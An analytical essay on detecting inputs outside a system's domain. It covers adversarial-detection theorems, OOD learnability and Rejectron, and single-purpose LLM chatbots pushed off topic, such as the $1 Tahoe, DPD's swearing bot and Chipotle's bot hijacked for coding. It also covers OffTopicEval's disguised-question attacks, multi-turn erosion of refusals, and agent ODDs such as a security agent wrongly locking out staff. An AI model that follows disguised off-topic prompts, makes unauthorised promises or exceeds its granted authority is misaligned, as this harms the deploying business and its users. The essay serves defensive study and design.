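Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be to detect that an image has been altered than to label it correctly. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε, meaning that it labels the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Then anyone with unlimited computing time can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

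An attacker moves an image x by at most ε/2, to x′. The new classifier runs the detector on x′ and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The image it finds is at most ε/2 from x′, so it is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted this image, so the label is correct.

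Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender repeats each binary digit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one. If the sender transmits 000 and 011 arrives, the receiver can tell that the message is damaged but will wrongly change it to 111.

Tramèr also proved the reverse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so a detector built from it would have a robust accuracy of at least 73.71% at 16/255. But the detector would also reject unattacked images within 8/255 of a differently labelled image, so its guaranteed accuracy without an attack would be only 73.71%, compared with the classifier's 93.68%.

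The theorem is useful for checking claims that seem too good. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not adapt to the detector.

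The implied classifier is far too slow to use because it may have to search an enormous number of images. A sceptic could therefore accept that one of these detectors works without expecting a breakthrough in practical classification. Tramèr answers that more data has so far made classifiers more robust, whereas nobody knows how to get the same benefit from a slow search at the time of use. This answer is a judgement about known methods, not part of the proof.

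The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to a third image through x′ is never shorter than going there directly. The usual measure of a printed patch's size does not satisfy it, so the theorem does not cover patches. The theorem also does not apply to an overturned bus, because that is not a small change to an upright one.

### What familiar examples can teach

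A detector of unfamiliar input usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, because its maker cannot collect every input that might occur. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, sets out when such learning is impossible. One requirement for learning is that a single rule achieve the lowest possible error on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. No rule can do this if the same input can occur in both groups, because accepting it is an error in one group and rejecting it is an error in the other.

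Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that learning can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, which disproved a conjecture in the 2022 paper. Suppose a detector learns from rainfall readings of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.1 mm per hour. An unfamiliar reading might be 3.0 or even 0.5001. Infinitely many divisions between familiar and unfamiliar fit any finite set of readings, and the detector has no basis in those readings for choosing one.

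The problem becomes solvable if the maker knows that a gap separates familiar readings from unfamiliar ones. If every unfamiliar reading differs from every possible familiar one by more than 0.2, the detector can accept any reading within 0.2 of a training example and reject the rest. It will then never accept an unfamiliar reading, though at first it will reject some familiar ones, such as 0.8. It will reject fewer of these as the examples fill in the range.

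Garov and Chaudhuri also obtained positive results without a gap by assuming that probability changes smoothly between nearby inputs. In both cases, the maker can determine in advance how many examples are needed if the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size. Otherwise, that number depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and the usual benchmarks have such properties.

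An attacker has no reason to preserve those properties. If the gap is known, the detector remains safe from attackers who can send only inputs beyond it. But an attacker who can make an unacceptable input closer than 0.2 to a familiar one breaks the proof's assumption. The results also limit needless rejections only on average, so an attacker may still be able to cause many by repeating one unusual but legitimate input.

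### Abstaining after the attacker has moved

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier can cope with arbitrary inputs if it may abstain and receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs before choosing which ones to answer. The attacker may know everything about the classifier and replace any number of the test inputs with anything.

Examining inputs as a batch is essential. If a classifier fixes in advance which inputs it will answer, an attacker can search for one that it misclassifies and submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal by itself, but thousands of nearly identical inputs are suspicious as a group.

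Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another rule of the same general type that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on remaining inputs that make up more than a chosen share of the whole batch. Because the true labelling rule is always one of the candidates, the classifier's errors on the remaining inputs can then make up no more than that share. The algorithm rarely abstains on unaltered test inputs because they come from the same source as the training examples, which it never rejects.

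With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of errors and the share of needless abstentions are both at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted rules are. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if the reading lies between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2. With 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the bound for such rules is 7.6%. With a million of each, it falls to 0.9%. A large neural network is so flexible that the bound can exceed 100%, and then it guarantees nothing.

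The proof also assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same between training and use, and that some permitted rule labels every input correctly. If the best permitted rule is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee that both errors and needless abstentions stay below about 3.5%.

A small experiment suggests that the idea can work beyond the cases the bound covers. The researchers trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, found one misclassified example of each letter, and added 3,000 copies of each example to the test set, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that abstains without using information from the batch, got all the copies wrong. A simplified version of the new method, which trained a model to tell training images from test images, kept both errors and needless abstentions low. SelectiveNet did very well, however,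 when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters not chosen to fool it.

### How the theorems fit together

The theorems appear to conflict only if one ignores what the monitor knows and when the attacker has to commit.

| Result | Available to the monitor | Possible inputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | One input at a time, under a rule fixed before the attack | Small changes to familiar inputs | Detection at ε is as hard as classification at ε/2, apart from computing time |
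| Garov and Chaudhuri | Familiar examples only | Familiar inputs mixed with inputs from an unknown source | Impossible in general, but possible with a known gap or smoothness |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Labelled familiar examples and an unlabelled test batch | Anything | Few errors and few needless abstentions, if the labelling rule is simple and stays the same |

Tramèr's result links progress on detection to progress on classification, but it does not rule out a good detector. The link does not apply to Rejectron because Rejectron selects which inputs to reject after the attacker has committed to a batch, whereas Tramèr's attacker chooses inputs after the detector is fixed.

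Goldwasser and colleagues also set an easier task than Garov and Chaudhuri. Rejectron does not have to recognise every unfamiliar input, because it may label one as long as the label is correct. It also has the test batch, which shows which unfamiliar inputs have arrived. This avoids the problem that familiar examples alone fit infinitely many divisions between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The furniture shop could use this approach by collecting photographs of damaged goods all day and approving refunds in the evening. Twenty customers who sent almost the same picture of a broken chair would then stand out. A driving system has to act on each frame as it arrives, so it could use a batch only to find attacks that had already happened.

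## Language models deployed for a single purpose

A classifier given an input outside its domain usually gives a wrong answer, but a language model may give a good one. The furniture shop's chatbot is meant to handle orders, deliveries, returns and products, but it probably runs on a general model that can also write software, translate poetry and explain tax law. The shop did not build the model and cannot remove these abilities. The simplest way to limit the chatbot is to describe its permitted tasks in the system prompt and rely on the model to refuse everything else.

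The accepted region therefore starts out far larger than the declared domain. For the motorway feature, accepting undeclared conditions that the system could handle did little harm. A chatbot's extra abilities are more of a problem because they attract people who want to use them at the owner's expense. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) illustrates another problem with an assistant that exists only to explain the settings of a clinical research program. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, its answer may break regulations or professional rules even if the information is correct.

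### Chatbots led off their subject

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer, discovered that its chatbot would discuss subjects other than cars. Chris White, a software engineer, noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT" in the chat window. According to Futurism, he asked the chatbot to write code to see how general it was. Another user got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

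The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* could not confirm the screenshots first-hand, but the Watsonville dealer took the chatbot down. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian tried chatbots from the same supplier at other dealers, and they refused every question that was not about cars, including some that the testers had loosely connected to cars. The Watsonville dealer did not honour the $1 offer, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

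A month later, the delivery company DPD had a similar problem in Britain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, could not get the company's chatbot to connect him to a person. He asked it for a joke and then a poem about its failings, and it gave him both. It also swore at his request, after first replying that its rules forbade swearing. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot, which seemed to be back within days. If that explanation is right, a test run before the update would have missed the problem.

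In March 2026, developers found that Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write Python code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how two of them connected Pepper to an ordinary coding tool, so that anyone could program at Chipotle's expense. The company soon changed the chatbot to prevent this, but one of the developers had already published the project and invited others to do the same with other companies' chatbots. Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a free public chatbot in this way was unlikely to be a federal crime, though it might breach Chipotle's terms of use, and that inviting others to do it carried more legal risk.

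These episodes caused the companies some embarrassment and perhaps added to their computing bills. CX Foundation suggests that such lapses become serious when they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. But a chatbot can get those subjects wrong without anyone manipulating it, as Air Canada's did in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel.

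In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The decision does not establish whether the chatbot used a language model. A stricter limit on the subjects the chatbot could discuss would not have helped Moffatt, because it was there to answer questions like his.

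The man who got the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to a $1 sale would have had a weaker claim, since he could hardly argue that he had reasonably relied on its answer. However, Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot with no authority to change a contract can still make the company liable by misleading a customer.

### Measuring how often models leave their purpose

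News reports cover the chatbots that failed in public, so they cannot show how common such failures are. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this by building 21 single-purpose chatbots for tasks such as banking help and medical scheduling. Their system prompts were more thorough than many that companies use. Each described the chatbot's role, listed what it could and could not do, and included a standard refusal, sample answers and rules for resisting manipulation.

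Every chatbot received three groups of questions:

- 50 proper questions about its subject, which three people had checked.
- 3,351 direct off-topic questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- The same 3,351 questions in disguise, after another language model had reworded them to look like part of the chatbot's business.

Another model compared the disguised questions with the originals and rated about 98.6% as keeping their content. The researchers repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi. They tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed models, available only through their makers' services.

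In their introduction, Lei and colleagues state that models missed an average of 12.24% of direct off-topic questions and 70.72% of disguised ones. Both figures cover only three of the models, and the second is mislabelled. In their results, 70.72 percentage points is the drop in the three models' average refusal rate, from 87.76% for direct questions to 17.04% for disguised ones, so the models missed 82.96% of the disguised questions. Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, the average miss rates in English were 30.3% for direct questions and 74.2% for disguised ones.

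These are some of the English results, in per cent except for the score:

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
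| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |

The score combines the share of proper questions accepted, A, with the average of the two refusal rates, R. It is their harmonic mean, 2AR / (A + R). For Qwen-3 235B, R is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01, so the score is

2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

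The harmonic mean is zero for a chatbot that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing, as it should be. But the two refusal rates are averaged first, so a near-perfect result on direct questions can offset a bad one on disguised questions. A chatbot that answered every disguised question and handled all the others perfectly would still score 66.7. Qwen-3 235B failed to refuse 71.3% of the disguised questions. Its score would be 44.5 if R included only disguised questions, which are the ones a determined user would send.

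Even that figure covers only one attempt per question. If each rewording had an independent 28.70% chance of refusal, a user who tried three would get an answer 97.6% of the time. But a model that refuses one wording is probably more likely to refuse the next, so the true rate would be lower.

The score also doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. Mistral 24B and Qwen-3 235B have similar scores, but Mistral refused more than a quarter of the proper questions. The furniture shop would probably prefer Qwen if it mainly worried about losing customers, and Mistral if a wrong answer could be expensive.

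How much an off-topic answer reveals about more serious failures is debatable. Lei and colleagues argue that a chatbot that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this shows how it would treat more important rules. Yet a model might answer a history question because its makers trained it to be helpful, and still firmly refuse an improper refund. The test did not include requests for such refunds, so it cannot settle the question.

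### What made the results better or worse

Larger models generally did better, though not consistently. Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably help. Of the seven sizes of Qwen-3 available with and without reasoning, five scored lower in English with it. The 32B version fell from 71.61 to 34.17, but the 30B version rose from 65.10 to 88.64, the highest English score of any open-weight model tested. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning may give a model more opportunity to justify accepting a disguised question, but this would not explain the 30B result.

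Models resisted disguised questions better in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 61.57% of them in Hindi, more than twice its English rate. The researchers translated the questions from English, which may have weakened the disguise.

A chatbot became easier to mislead after it had answered one disguised question. In a test with a chatbot for personnel matters, Llama-3.3 70B at first refused 68.92% of disguised questions, far above its average for all 21 purposes. After it had answered one earlier in the conversation, it refused only 2.79%. Mistral 24B fell from 92.92% to 29.17%. A filter that examines one message at a time would miss this change, and so would a test that starts a new conversation for every question.

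Lei and colleagues also tried two remedies that add an instruction after the user's message. The first is an instruction to concentrate on the system prompt before responding. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.21% to 85.43% and its score from 53.92 to 94.99, while the chatbot still accepted 98.29% of proper questions. Qwen-3 30B's score rose from 65.10 to 91.86. The second is an instruction to reduce the question to its shortest form and respond to that, which removes much of the disguise. It raised Llama's score by 23 points and that of Microsoft's Phi-4 by 17.

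These instructions are easy to add, but a shop would have to test them on its own model and in its customers' languages. With the reminder about the system prompt, Google's Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37.14% of proper English questions, down from 73.71%. In Hindi, Mistral 24B accepted only 18.57%. Among closed models, GPT-5 gained about three points from either remedy, but the reminder lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 8.46 points because the model refused many more proper questions.

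The strong results for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a system prompt can work well with a capable model, but not that it works against someone who keeps trying. Lei and colleagues changed one off-topic coding question further and got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer it. They withheld the details for safety reasons.

The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. But companies' chatbots were still going off topic in 2026. In March, CX Foundation reported that users were getting Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do unrelated work, and that Amazon had not yet stopped them. The Information reported that Sierra, which supplies chatbots, had to apologise to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got its chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. These reports do not show how good the underlying models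 or prompts were.

### Prompts, filters and rules on actions

Safety training may not cover every form of input that a model understands, and Zhou concludes that regulated software also needs external guardrails and independent tests. An analyst quoted by CX Foundation likewise advises companies to enforce a chatbot's scope in the product as well as in the prompt. A company can do this by filtering messages before they reach the model or by restricting which actions can run after it responds.

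*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) presents a filter that needs only examples of proper requests. It runs a message through a language model and records the values in each layer. A sparse autoencoder, an additional network, translates these values into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics such as company takeovers or software updates. The filter discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.

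The filter learns from the proper requests how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next. It then scores how unusual a new message is by averaging −log p over the message's transitions between features, where p is the probability of each transition. A transition with a probability of one half contributes 0.69, while one with a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9. A high average suggests that the message lies outside the domain.

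The researchers tested the filter with two versions of Google's Gemma-2 model. It worked well when the subjects were very different. For example, it separated newsgroup posts from four other collections, including film reviews, with an AUROC of 92% to 99%. A simpler comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on proper text did even better on those collections but was worse at separating news topics from each other.

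The filter did much worse on CLINC150, a collection of requests to virtual assistants with 150 permitted purposes. Its AUROC was 74% with the smaller model and 84% with the larger one. At a threshold that caught 95% of requests outside those purposes, the larger model's filter would also have rejected 48% of the permitted requests. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate so many narrow purposes. The furniture shop has far fewer permitted tasks, so the filter might work better there, but it would also need to make finer distinctions than those between newsgroup posts and film reviews.

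Some of the errors came from how the domain was defined. When the filter was trained on business news, it accepted an article about Intel's profits that was labelled as science and technology in the collection. A person might well have done the same. The furniture shop would face this problem if a customer asked whether a chair is suitable for someone with back pain, which is both a product question and a medical one.

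Shaheen and Mendelson did not test questions reworded to resemble the shop's business. Such a question might produce many of the same features as a real one, and the filter would then let it through. They recommend using the filter as one layer among several, with human review for important actions.

A rule on actions can be enforced without interpreting the message. The furniture shop's ODD excludes refunds above €100, and its payment software can reject any such refund no matter what the customer wrote or the model replied. The table compares how the three controls would probably handle three requests outside the shop's domain.

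| Control | A poem insulting the shop | A school essay disguised as a product question | A refund of €150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually refused | Depends heavily on the model | Usually refused, but the customer can argue |
| Filter on inputs | Usually blocked | May pass | Likely to pass, since refunds are a permitted subject |
| Rule on actions | No effect | No effect | Blocked |

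The rule is the most dependable control for the request that could cost the shop most, but it has gaps. A customer could ask for two refunds of €75 unless the software also limits the total for each order. The rule also cannot prevent harm done by words alone, such as the advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave. The shop could reduce that risk by having ordinary software write any sentence that states a price, a deadline or a refund, using values from its database. For chatbots like Chipotle's, limiting the length and number of replies would at least cap the cost of off-topic use.

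More complex rules can also restrict the order in which an agent acts. An agent is a language model that uses software tools or machines to carry out tasks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems that enforce rules while an agent runs. AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases with coding agents. With Agent-C, agents followed the rules about the order of steps perfectly in simulated retail and airline tasks. A perfect result means that the agent obeyed the rules it was given, which may not include the rule needed to stop a particular attack.

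### Operational design domains for agents

Bensalem and colleagues also propose an ODD for language-model agents. Three of its five kinds of condition resemble those for a car: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day and who is present. The other two are governance, meaning who may authorise what, and social conditions such as privacy. Within this domain, further limits determine how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it can continue before a checkpoint. These limits tighten when conditions get worse. For example, an agent for the furniture shop might lose permission to issue refunds when the order database is unavailable but still answer questions about products.

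The ODD is part of an architecture with three layers of checks. The example is a care-home robot instructed to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or takes an active camera through a bathroom.
- The operational layer compares the plan with the ODD and the present state of the building. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit. It allows the robot through a dim corridor at reduced speed.
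- The functional layer supervises the movements themselves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract: if certain assumptions hold, the layer guarantees a certain property with a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For example, if each layer fails 1% of the time, all three guarantees hold at least 97% of the time. Each layer checks something different, so a strong layer cannot make up for a weak one.

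Bensalem and colleagues offer a tighter bound that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but it is not a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers fail together 10% of the time and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 100%. The error matters because layers that rely on the same language model are likely to fail together, as the researchers warn. Their simpler bound gives 70% here, which is correct but very cautious.

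Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guardrail can replace all three layers, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Nobody can know from the instructions alone that a resident will step into the corridor. This is a good reason to check at several stages, but a weaker reason to require three separate components, since one program could run all the checks. They answer that such a program would still contain the same three stages, but hidden, so auditors could not assess them separately. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the functional layer would add little.

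The proposal is a position paper with a worked example and no experiment. The probabilities would be hard to estimate, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, and they would have to be re-estimated whenever the model changed. Like other failure rates measured in ordinary use, the estimates would not hold for an attacker who repeats the one instruction that defeats the user layer. The researchers say they are mainly concerned with safety rather than security. They leave to future work the messages from other agents, which could carry false information.

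*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) applies the idea to agents that defend computer networks, where attackers are part of the ordinary environment. Its ODD specifies combinations of the equipment or accounts affected, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the permitted response. In the paper's example, an agent may isolate a computer during supervised operation if that computer is not running live services. It must not cancel every user's login credentials, and it must ask a person before acting if it lacks current information about planned maintenance.

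The framework also estimates the probability that a qualified person could override an action in time, using records of how quickly staff responded to earlier requests. This lets an auditor check human oversight. Other requirements include logs that the agent cannot alter, rehearsed ways to reverse its actions and at least two independent ways to stop it.

Kang and colleagues analyze two failures. In one, an agent sees a server renaming large numbers of files, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration that the agent had no record of. In the other, clocks drift apart during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. An agent with too much authority interprets the failed logins as an attack and locks everyone out. Under the framework, both actions fall outside the ODD, and safeguards such as approval by two people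 before a mass lockout should have prevented them.

The researchers describe this evaluation as "analytic and scenario-based" and did not measure a working security centre. The scenarios show that the framework can assign responsibility after a failure whose cause is known, but not how often an agent would recognise at the time that it had left its domain.

Both failures were accidents, but an attacker could try to cause the same ones. Someone who produced thousands of failed logins might get the agent to lock out the staff, much as protesters used traffic cones to stop robotaxis. Removing the agent's power to impose mass lockouts, as Kang and colleagues recommend after the login failure, would protect against that attack even if the agent misread every signal. The ODD also makes an exception that may temporarily allow the agent to isolate live services when there are strong signs of ransomware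 and a recent check has shown that the system's components are genuine. An attacker who could fake those signs could widen the agent's authority and then use it against the network.

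## How defining the domain early is meant to reduce attacks

The furniture shop's payment software can block a €150 refund because someone decided beforehand that refunds above €100 were outside the chatbot's domain. Without that decision, the programmer would have had no limit to enter, and the testers would have had no reason to ask the chatbot for a €101 refund.

Some safety researchers want makers to define the operational design domain (ODD) at the scoping stage, when a project has a purpose but no data or model yet. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) divide a system's life into scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. Their list of AI hazards, which are root causes of AI risk, begins with an inadequate ODD. They reason that a poor ODD limits how well makers can test what the system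 has learned and detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Schnitzer and colleagues consider failures of every kind, and the argument about attacks extends their reasoning. A domain defined at the start determines which data the maker collects, which boundary cases testers try, what the monitor measures, what the fallback does and what the maker tells users. Each of these decisions can remove an opportunity for attack, and each takes more work if made late.

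### What each decision takes from an attacker

If the makers of the motorway feature specify before recording any data that it must work on wet nights, they know to record on wet nights, which leaves an attacker fewer conditions in which the model has little experience. If they notice the gap only after training, they have to wait for rain, record and label new scenes, and retrain the model. They also have to repeat the dry-weather tests, because retraining can change how the car behaves on dry roads. However, better coverage does little against small calculated changes, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier showed.

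Testers can also use a written limit to decide which conditions to test. If 3% of driving happens on wet nights, 3,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary driving include about 90 on wet nights. A feature that fails in 1% of wet-night situations would have about a 40% chance of passing all 90. Testers who know that wet nights are in the domain can run 3,000 tests in those conditions and will almost certainly find the problem before an attacker does.

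*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests adding a safety margin around the expected conditions. For example, the makers of a car could promise that it works in up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour but train and test it in up to 3.5 mm. An attacker who made the rain sensor read 1 mm too low would then gain nothing. Adding this margin after release requires retraining the car or lowering the promised limit, which takes away something customers have paid for. The paper also suggests warning users near the edge, but cautions that the edge may be hard to detect and that validating an ODD is an open research question.

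A monitor is most expensive to change late when it depends on hardware. A maker who writes "visibility of at least 200 m" into the domain definition before designing the car can fit an instrument that measures visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has only cameras, and adding another kind of sensor to cars already on the road would mean physically modifying each one. Conditions that software can check, such as a map-based rule against roads with cross-traffic, are cheaper to add. With either kind of monitor, an attacker can no longer take the system into excluded conditions unnoticed, but can now target the monitor itself.

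The fallback matters more when attackers want the system to stop. A robotaxi company that considered objects on the bonnet during scoping could have planned for remote staff to inspect the car and someone nearby to clear it. Protesters with traffic cones would still have stopped cars, but for less time. A company that discovers the problem on the street has to find the staff and write the procedure while its cars are blocking traffic.

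Telling users about the limits mainly prevents accidents, and it also tells attackers where the limits are. The shop can publish its €100 limit with little risk because the payment software enforces it whether or not customers know about it. Publishing a limit that exists only in a system prompt is riskier. Telling users late is less effective because they have already formed habits. US regulators were still finding that drivers expected too much of Autopilot years after the first fatal crash.

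A weakness of defining the domain early is that an omission can affect every later step. If the ODD does not mention the condition of road signs, the developers may collect no pictures of signs with stickers on them, the testers may not try any, and the monitor will have no measurement for them. A team that collected data without a written domain might have photographed some stickered signs by chance.

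### What risk catalogues recommend

Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 hazards and assign each to the stages at which it can arise. An inadequate ODD can arise at every stage except modelling. They class it as procedural, meaning it comes from people's decisions, and want domain experts as well as developers to deal with it. Ten of the 24 hazards are procedural, eleven are technical, and three also involve social values, such as discrimination in the data.

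They know of no quantitative test for procedural hazards. Instead, the people responsible document their reasons and someone else checks those reasons. A reviewer can therefore find an ODD convincing even though it leaves out the variable an attacker will use.

Only one hazard on the list, data poisoning, is an attack by definition. "Lack of robustness" covers large changes in output after small changes in input, whether or not an attacker causes them, and "unreliability in corner cases" covers rare or ambiguous inputs. Schnitzer and colleagues do not trace either of these hazards to the ODD.

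The TAID Working Group's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025), a catalogue for European defence projects, also treats the two subjects separately. It attributes unsuitable test data to an undefined or wrongly defined target domain, and warns that the maker may end up fitting the system to the wrong domain. Its separate entry on evasion attacks lists monitoring, training on manipulated inputs and specifying a threat model as remedies, but doesn't mention the domain.

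*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, makes the same division. It places attacks under privacy and security, and lack of robustness under system safety. An attacker who hides fog from a car's monitor exploits both a security weakness and a lack of robustness.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) come closer to connecting them in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI. They recommend that red teams, testers who act as attackers, fit their work to the users, sensitivity and scale of the actual deployment, which is possible only if somebody has described that deployment. The attacks in the catalogue include harmful requests written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, or in languages that were rare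 in the model's training. Because the furniture shop's domain covers only English and French, a simple language check could reject many of these messages before they reached the model. The shop would have no grounds for rejecting them if it had never chosen its languages.

The case for early definition as a defence rests mostly on reasoning, because none of these catalogues compares attacks on systems whose makers defined the domain early with attacks on those whose makers defined it late.

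### A domain for general AI systems

The maker of a general-purpose model does not know what its buyers will do with it. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this makes the model's risk impossible to assess in general. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both depend on how the model is used. For example, an invented number does far more damage in a prescription than in a poem. Khlaaf notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. A general model would likewise need a separate assessment for each intended use.

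Khlaaf extends the ODD to such systems with five categories. Applied to a fraudulent refund from the furniture shop, they might be filled in like this:

- Application or domain: commerce.
- Users and agents: the customer, and any employee who approves refunds.
- Vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm arises: the chat window and the text typed into it.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, disability or language: customers whose French the model understands less well than their English.
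- Assets: the shop's money and its order database.

The assessor gives each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Small fraudulent refunds might start at 4A and fall to 4D once the payment software enforces a limit. The assessor repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

Khlaaf wants assessors to consider how the categories interact, which is thorough but laborious. Her sample lists contain 16 kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which give 2,128 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers any vectors. Someone would have to identify the irrelevant combinations, which for a furniture shop would be most of them.

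The categories help an assessor look for hazards but, unlike those in ISO's standard for driving, they do not set limits. No monitor could compare a message with "commerce", so the shop would still have to turn the assessor's findings into conditions that software can check, such as the €100 limit.

This scheme covers attackers but doesn't focus on them. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. She considers threat modelling poorly suited to measuring the harm a system may do, but the wider assessment can include threats as a type of hazard. She also thinks much of what AI developers call red teaming is really boundary testing, in which testers try unusual inputs to discover unknown failures. A team needs to know where the boundary is before it can do this systematically.

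### A pedestrian braking system from domain to test results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks and a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground.

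The researchers deliberately chose a tiny ODD:

- Road: a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings and open green fields.
- Conditions: clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and no dirt on the sensors.
- Traffic: the car's own speed up to 70 km/h, and no other vehicles.
- Pedestrians: none or one, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

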